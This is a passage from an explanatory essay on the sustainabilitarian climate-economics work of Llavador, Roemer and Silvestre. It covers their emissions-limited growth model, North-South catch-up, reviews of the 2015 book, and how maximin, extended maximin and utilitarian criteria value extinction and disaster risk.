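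Cutting emissions is far more expensive. In the production formula, output is proportional to emissions raised to the power 0.091. A cut in American emissions from 1.6 GtC a year to about 0.1 GtC therefore lowers output by about 23% if labour, capital and knowledge stay the same. If emissions had been determined within the model, the limit would almost certainly have been much weaker, with atmospheric carbon closer to the catastrophic level. The case for 450 ppm comes from climate science outside the model. The model only calculates how well people can live within that limit.

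The figure of 23% is uncertain. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre take the power of 0.091 from an earlier model by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer and apply it to a cut of more than 90%. Cheap clean energy would lower the cost of the cut, while industries that cannot do without fossil fuels would raise it. The model treats all its technology as known and allows for neither possibility.

### How much is due to the policy?

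Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre do not estimate what would happen without their policy, so the first generation's gain of 17% or 26% does not measure the policy's effect. Teaching in 2000 was already enough to make the next generation 18% more skilled, which would raise welfare by about 11% through better leisure even if nothing else changed. The comparison between growth rates is more informative, because every path starts from the same economy and has the same emissions limit.

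The productivity of education matters in every version. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre lowered its value from 35.45 to 31, which they consider unrealistically low, and found that the country could still sustain welfare 9.8% above its 2000 level with the larger emissions share and 2% above it with the smaller one. They got similar results when they tried other values for the catastrophic carbon level and for the effects of carbon and emissions.

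These checks still assume that more teaching always produces proportionally more skill. On that assumption, if a generation spent nearly all its time on teaching, the next would be about 35 times as skilled. The discounted sum of welfare therefore has no upper limit unless the discount rate on welfare is above about 15% a year, ten times Nordhaus's rate. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre see this as a problem for discounted utilitarianism, but it is also a reason to be wary of the education formula. Growth of 2% a year relies on the formula over a more modest range, because education takes up only 4.7% of people's time. But the formula must still hold in every future generation.

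Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre used American data because they could not find reliable figures for the whole world. Their results therefore apply to a rich country whose people already have a lot of capital and education, and do not determine how much of the remaining carbon budget poorer countries should have.

### Rich and poor countries

The 2015 book uses a model of two regions. In a review published in Shen (2017), *Book Reviews*, the economist Amitrajeet Batabyal explains that the United States represents the North and China the South. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre divide each generation's emissions budget between the regions so that average welfare in the South catches up with the North's after three generations, or 75 years.

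Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre do not want a climate agreement to change the date at which the South catches up with the North. An earlier date would favour the South and a later one the North, so the existing date is a natural point of compromise. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that bargainers often settle on an outcome that stands out to both sides.

The date at which the South catches up with the North stays the same if an agreement slows growth in both regions by the same factor. Suppose that people in the North have four times the income of people in the South. The South catches up in 75 years if it grows at about 3.9% a year while the North grows at 2%, or at 2.9% while the North grows at 1%.

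Llavador and colleagues conclude that income per person in rich countries should grow by no more than 1% a year. Poor countries should grow faster until they catch up, though more slowly than currently projected. They believe the world could then limit warming to 2°C, but acknowledge that such a slowdown would be politically and economically difficult. The book's limit on growth in rich countries is much stricter than the model of the United States alone would suggest, since growth of 2% a year in that model required almost no sacrifice.

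Batabyal accepts the aim of equality between regions but thinks the choice of 75 years is poorly justified. The objection is serious, because people can share a focal point only if they already agree on roughly when the South would catch up. If Chinese and American negotiators expected different dates, each side could claim that its own forecast was neutral.

### Reviews of the book

Heal (2017) reviewed the book in *The Economics of the Climate*, a survey of the field for the *Journal of Economic Literature*. The CFA Institute (2018), an association of investment professionals, summarised the article and listed among the book's major contributions its decision to drop the damage function, the formula that converts warming into lost output. The book uses a 2°C limit instead, which avoids a long dispute over how to estimate the damage. But the limit itself then needs a defence, because such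 a model cannot show whether 1.5°C or 2.5°C would be better for the worst-off generation.

Heal called Llavador and colleagues' conclusion "both encouraging and an implicit call to action". He also argues in his survey that models combining the economy and the climate can help people understand how such systems behave but are not accurate enough for quantitative conclusions. By that standard, the finding that a little more teaching can make a lot of growth possible deserves more confidence than the estimate that this would lower welfare by 0.85%. Heal also bases the case for climate action on the small risk of a disaster, which the calibrated model leaves out.

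Gregor Schwerhoff, writing in the *Journal of Economics*, praised Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre for stating all their assumptions and printing the full computer code. Batabyal was impressed by how much the measure of welfare changes the recommended policy. When the aim is to sustain welfare instead of consumption, the long-run stock of knowledge is more than twice as large and education is more than four times as large. But he pointed out that the authors assume some of the mathematical results behind these findings without proving them, so it is unclear how far the findings extend.

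## How does the criterion treat human extinction and other catastrophes?

The calibrated climate model assumes that humanity will last forever. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre drop that assumption in *Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain* (2010), which uses a simpler model that leaves out the climate. In this model, each generation that comes into existence has a fixed chance, p, of being the last. Roemer accepts the risk of extinction as the one good reason for a utilitarian to discount the utility of future generations. The 2010 paper shows what that risk implies for a sustainabilitarian.

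### Histories of different lengths

A history is a list of welfare levels, u1 to uT, that ends with generation T. A utilitarian scores it by the sum. A sustainabilitarian scores it by min[u1, ..., uT], the welfare of the worst-off generation that actually lived. Nobody knows T in advance, so the observer chooses the path with the highest expected score:

p × u1 + (1 − p)p × min[u1, u2] + (1 − p)²p × min[u1, u2, u3] + ...

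This seems to give the sustainabilitarian a reason to favour early generations. If p is 2.5%, the first generation is certain to exist but the fortieth has only a 37% chance of existing, so resources saved for the fortieth will probably be wasted.

Whether the observer should act on that reason depends on how productive the economy is. The 2010 model resembles the climate model but leaves out knowledge and carbon. In it, one unit of skilled labour spent on teaching gives the next generation k units of skilled labour. Llavador and colleagues put k at about 20, because about 5% of the labour force teaches.

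Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre prove that the discounted utilitarian sum can be made infinite if βk is above 1, where β = 1 − p. Under the same condition, the sustainabilitarian's best path is the same as if extinction were impossible, with equal welfare for every generation. They consider this their most important result. With β at 0.975 and k at 20, βk is 19.5, so the condition is met. Their proof covers economies that start with capital and skills in the right proportions to stay constant, and they conjecture that the result holds for other starting points too.

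Roemer explains the result by saying that a large k makes society so wealthy that it can provide for people who may never live. Consider a simplified example with no goods, in which welfare is just skilled leisure. The first generation has 100 units of skilled labour. If it uses 5 units for teaching and enjoys 95, the next generation also starts with 100, and every generation can have 95. If the first generation instead enjoys 96 and teaches with 4, the second starts with 80, and the highest level that all later generations can enjoy is 76. The expected score is then 0.025 × 96 + 0.975 × 76 = 76.5, far below 95.

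If the first generation gets one extra unit, every later generation loses 19. The trade would be worth making only if each generation had more than a 95% chance of being the last. Giving later generations more than 95 units doesn't help either, because it leaves the first generation with less and so lowers the minimum.

### A fixed stock

The risk of extinction matters a great deal in an economy that cannot produce anything. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre also study such an economy, in which all generations share a fixed stock of one good, like a cake. An infinite number of generations cannot each have the same positive amount, so an observer who ignored extinction could not guarantee every generation a share.

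Once the observer allows for extinction, the sustainabilitarian and the discounted utilitarian choose the same path. Both give later generations less because they are less likely to exist. Welfare therefore never rises, so the worst-off generation in any history is the last one, and the sustainabilitarian's expected score becomes p times the discounted utilitarian sum. If welfare is the square root of consumption and p is 2.5%, each generation consumes about 5% of what is left. If marginal welfare at zero consumption is finite, both observers eventually leave generations with nothing.

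An economy that produces goods but has βk below 1 falls between these cases. If it starts with enough capital, the two observers agree, and welfare declines over time. With less capital, they can disagree. In one example that Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre compute, the sustainabilitarian gives the first generation more than the utilitarian does and every later generation about 1.5% less.

### How far the result extends

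Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre only conjecture that the result carries over to the climate model, but Roemer applied it there in a 2011 lecture. He said that the sustainabilitarian can ignore extinction as long as the risk is below 0.24% a year, and noted that Stern assumed 0.1%. A risk of 0.24% a year adds up to about 21% over a century.

That limit is much stricter than the one the simple formula gives. With k at 20, βk stays above 1 until the extinction risk reaches about 11% a year. With k at 35.45, the climate model's value, the limit is about 13%. Roemer did not explain the difference in the lecture. Stern's figure is well below all three limits, so the difference does not change his conclusion.

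Roemer also conjectured that the result holds for the sustainable growth criterion whenever the utilitarian sum can be made infinite. In the leisure-only example, the condition with growth is slightly stricter. βk has to be above 1 + g, because the welfare promised to later generations keeps rising and so takes more to provide. For growth of 2% a year, βk is 19.5 and 1 + g is 1.64, so the condition is easily met.

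### Would a utilitarian starve the first generation?

If many paths have infinite sums, a utilitarian needs another way to compare them. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre use an overtaking criterion that the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proposed in 2007. One path is at least as good as another if, up to some date, its discounted sum is at least as large and, after that date, every generation is at least as well off. Under this criterion, a path with faster long-run growth always ranks above one with slower growth.

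In the leisure-only example, the first generation could keep 5 units for itself and teach with 95. If each later generation split its units in the same proportion, welfare would rise 19-fold each generation, from 5 to 95 to 1,805 and so on. This path beats one that gives every generation 95. But a path that grows slightly faster beats it, so there is no best path. The better the path, the closer the first generation comes to having nothing. Roemer says the utilitarian would "almost starve the early generations". He and his colleagues blame utilitarianism for this, not the overtaking criterion.

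The argument relies on a welfare index without diminishing returns. Welfare doubles if consumption and educated leisure both double, and the utilitarian cares as much about one more unit for someone with 1,805 as for someone with 5. Many economists would instead add up a concave function of the index, such as u^(1−η)/(1−η), which gives less weight to gains for the better off. With η at 2, the sum is finite, and the best path in the example begins 78, 344, 1,519. The first generation has 18% less than under pure sustainability, which is a real sacrifice but far from starvation. With η at 4, the path begins 89, 188, 395.

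The objection can apply even when the sum is finite, and it applies to some utilitarians who accept diminishing returns. If the utilitarian adds up the logarithm of welfare (η = 1), there is a best path, and it begins 2.5, 49, 951. But all these paths rely on the education formula, which is doubtful for such large increases in skill.

The sustainabilitarian's result does not depend on the choice of index in this way. Equal welfare gives the same score whenever humanity ends, while the score of any other path depends on the date. If equal welfare already has the highest expected score, a concave rescaling can only favor it further, because it makes uncertain scores less attractive relative to certain ones (Jensen's inequality).

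### Extended maximin

Scoring a history by its worst-off generation can have the awkward result of ranking extinction above survival, as the economists Klaus Nehring, Andreu Mas-Colell and Geir Asheim pointed out to Llavador and colleagues. Suppose that two generations each have a welfare of 10 and humanity then dies out. This history scores 10. If humanity instead survives, with a welfare of 9 for the third generation and 10 for every later one, the history scores 9. The observer therefore prefers extinction to the survival of a generation that is slightly worse off than its ancestors.

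The growth criterion can even give a history a lower score because another generation lives, when that generation is better off than anyone before it. With g at 28% a generation, a history of 10 followed by 12.8 scores 10 if it ends there. If a third generation lives and has 15, the score falls to about 9.2.

Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre reply that their observer chooses a path and never chooses between such histories, because p alone determines how much of the path people live through. Planning to give the fifth generation nothing would not prevent that generation from existing, so the observer would rather plan to give it slightly less than the others. They accept that the problem would become serious if policy could change p.

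Nehring suggested multiplying the minimum by the number of generations. The example of 10 and 10 then scores 20, while a third generation with 9 raises the score to 27. The general version, extended maximin, scores a history as

(1 + (T − 1)θ) × min[u1, ..., uT]

where θ is between 0 and 1. Setting θ to 0 gives plain maximin, and setting it to 1 gives Nehring's version. The theorem about ignoring extinction holds for every θ in this range.

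Extended maximin has its own problem, which a referee raised. If θ is 1, ten generations with a welfare of 100 score 1,000, while 1,001 generations with a welfare of 1 score 1,001. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion, in which a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living ranks above a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Any θ above zero leads to this result if the worse-off population lasts long enough, and the smaller θ is, the longer it has to last.

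### The value of preventing extinction

Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre hold p fixed, so they do not calculate the value of lowering it. That value is easy to calculate from their formulas if every generation has the same welfare, Λ. The expected number of generations is 1/p, so a utilitarian values the path at Λ/p. Under extended maximin, the path is worth Λ(1 + θ(1 − p)/p). Under plain maximin, it is worth Λ whatever p is.

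The table shows the effect of halving p. The last column gives the largest share of welfare that every generation could give up in exchange for the reduction without lowering the score.

| | p = 2.5% | p = 1.25% | Largest worthwhile sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximin | Λ | Λ | none |
| Extended maximin, θ = 0.01 | 1.39Λ | 1.79Λ | 22% |
| Extended maximin, θ = 0.1 | 4.9Λ | 8.9Λ | 45% |
| Utilitarianism | 40Λ | 80Λ | 50% |

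Each term in the expected score must keep the factor p at the front. Roemer omits it from the sustainabilitarian's formula, which is harmless while p is constant. If p can change, omitting it makes prevention seem as valuable under plain maximin as under utilitarianism.

A sustainabilitarian might reply that the last generation in the model enjoys its full welfare, whereas real extinction would be terrible for the people who lived through it. Suppose, then, that extinction cuts the last generation's welfare to half of Λ. If p is constant and above zero, humanity is certain to die out at some point, so every history contains one generation with half of Λ. The score is therefore half of Λ whatever p is, and postponing extinction is still worth nothing.

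If welfare declines over time, a plain maximiner has a reason to want extinction sooner. In the cake example with square-root welfare, halving p lowers the best achievable expected score by about 30%, because humanity lasts longer and the stock must be shared among more generations.

Extended maximin avoids these results, but the answer depends heavily on θ. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre did not need to choose a value for θ, because their theorem holds for every value. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction would have to choose one, and the idea that everyone has an equal right to welfare does not determine how much a longer human history is worth.

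### Disasters that people survive

Plain maximin treats lesser catastrophes very differently. Suppose each generation also has a 1% chance of a disaster that halves its welfare but leaves its descendants unharmed. Before any policy change, p is 2.5%, and about 29% of histories contain at least one such disaster.

| | No change | Halve the disaster risk | Halve the extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
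| Plain maximin | 0.86Λ | 0.92Λ | 0.78Λ |
| Extended maximin, θ = 0.1 | 3.8Λ | 4.2Λ | 5.9Λ |
| Utilitarianism | 39.8Λ | 39.9Λ | 79.6Λ |

Under plain maximin, halving the disaster risk raises the score by about 7%, but halving the extinction risk lowers it by about 9%, because a disaster is more likely to occur at some point in a longer history. Utilitarians have the opposite priorities, because by their measure preventing a disaster that hurts one generation in a hundred adds very little, while doubling humanity's expected lifespan adds a great deal.

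Both attitudes are hard to accept in full. Many people would want to protect an unlucky generation even if its losses barely affected the total, but few would think a longer human future is worse because someone in it might be badly off.

If society faces several disasters, the plain maximiner also has to consider them together. With two independent disasters of this kind, the score is about 0.78Λ. Eliminating one raises it by 0.08Λ, and then eliminating the other adds 0.14Λ. Eliminating the first adds less because the remaining disaster may still lower the minimum.

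Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, found a related problem for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Even if averting each of several catastrophes would be worth the cost on its own, society should not necessarily avert them all. Martin and Pindyck developed a rule for choosing which to avert. A sustainabilitarian would need a similar rule, but one in which protection against one threat can become more valuable as society removes others.

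### Uncertainty about the climate

The 2010 paper deals only with uncertainty about how long humanity will last. Llavador and colleagues acknowledge that debates about global warming focus more on how much temperatures will rise for a given amount of atmospheric carbon, which raises quite different issues.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argues that limited evidence cannot rule out extreme damage. The resulting probability distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. If welfare can fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, the tail can dominate the calculation. Roemer agrees with Weitzman that this could make the discount rate a secondary issue, but insists that it is no substitute for getting the ethics right.

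Fat tails affect the sustainabilitarian's expected score much less, because the welfare index cannot fall below zero. A 1% chance of complete ruin lowers the expected score by at most 1% of what it would otherwise be. The sustainabilitarian is indifferent between a welfare of 50 for every generation and a coin toss that gives every generation either 100 or 0. Maximin is as averse as possible to inequality between generations, but taking the expected value of the minimum involves no aversion to a risk that all generations share.

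A more cautious observer could apply a concave rescaling to the minimum before taking the expected value. The theorem about ignoring extinction would still hold, but the rescaling could give much more weight to the worst climate outcomes, so the choice of scale matters a great deal for climate policy.

### When policy changes the risk

Several economists have tried to give longer histories some value without adopting the utilitarian sum. In 2015, Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber proposed scoring a history by its equally distributed equivalent, the welfare level that would be just as good if everyone had it. In its basic form, this rule gives a history of constant welfare the same score however long it lasts, so, like plain maximin, it is indifferent to extinction. Asheim and Zuber have combined their rank-discounted rule with a critical level of welfare. If everyone has the same welfare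 and it is above the critical level, each additional generation raises the score, but by less than the one before. Survival therefore has some value, but the total has an upper limit, so the number of generations cannot outweigh everything else.

In *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, Méjean and colleagues model the economy and the climate, with policy affecting the chance of early extinction. They use number-dampened utilitarianism, which multiplies average welfare by a factor that can rise more slowly than the number of people. The choice of factor lets the rule range from average to total utilitarianism. In extended maximin, θ similarly determines how much the number of people counts. They find that a preference for large populations and a low aversion to inequality favour more ambitious climate policy.

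*When opposites attract* shows that the best climate policy can change substantially if the risk of extinction depends on temperature. If the risk is unrelated to emissions, a utilitarian who is strongly averse to inequality wants to limit the burden on the present generation, which is poorer than later ones, so the best policy allows at least 3°C of warming when inequality aversion (η) is 1.7 or more. But if each degree of warming adds even a one-in-ten-million risk of extinction, a tighter carbon budget is optimal.

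The appropriate level of emissions cuts can also depend heavily on how the observer's aversion to risk enters the calculation. Méjean and colleagues, in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, describe this result from a 2015 study by Antoine Bommier and colleagues, in which pollution can trigger a collapse that amounts to human extinction.

Under plain maximin, an extinction risk of this kind would give a sustainabilitarian no reason to cut emissions. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre avoid the problem in their climate model by taking the limit of 450 ppm from climate science. If they chose the limit by plain maximin, they could cite the harm that warming would do to the people who lived through it, but not the risk that nobody would live after those people.
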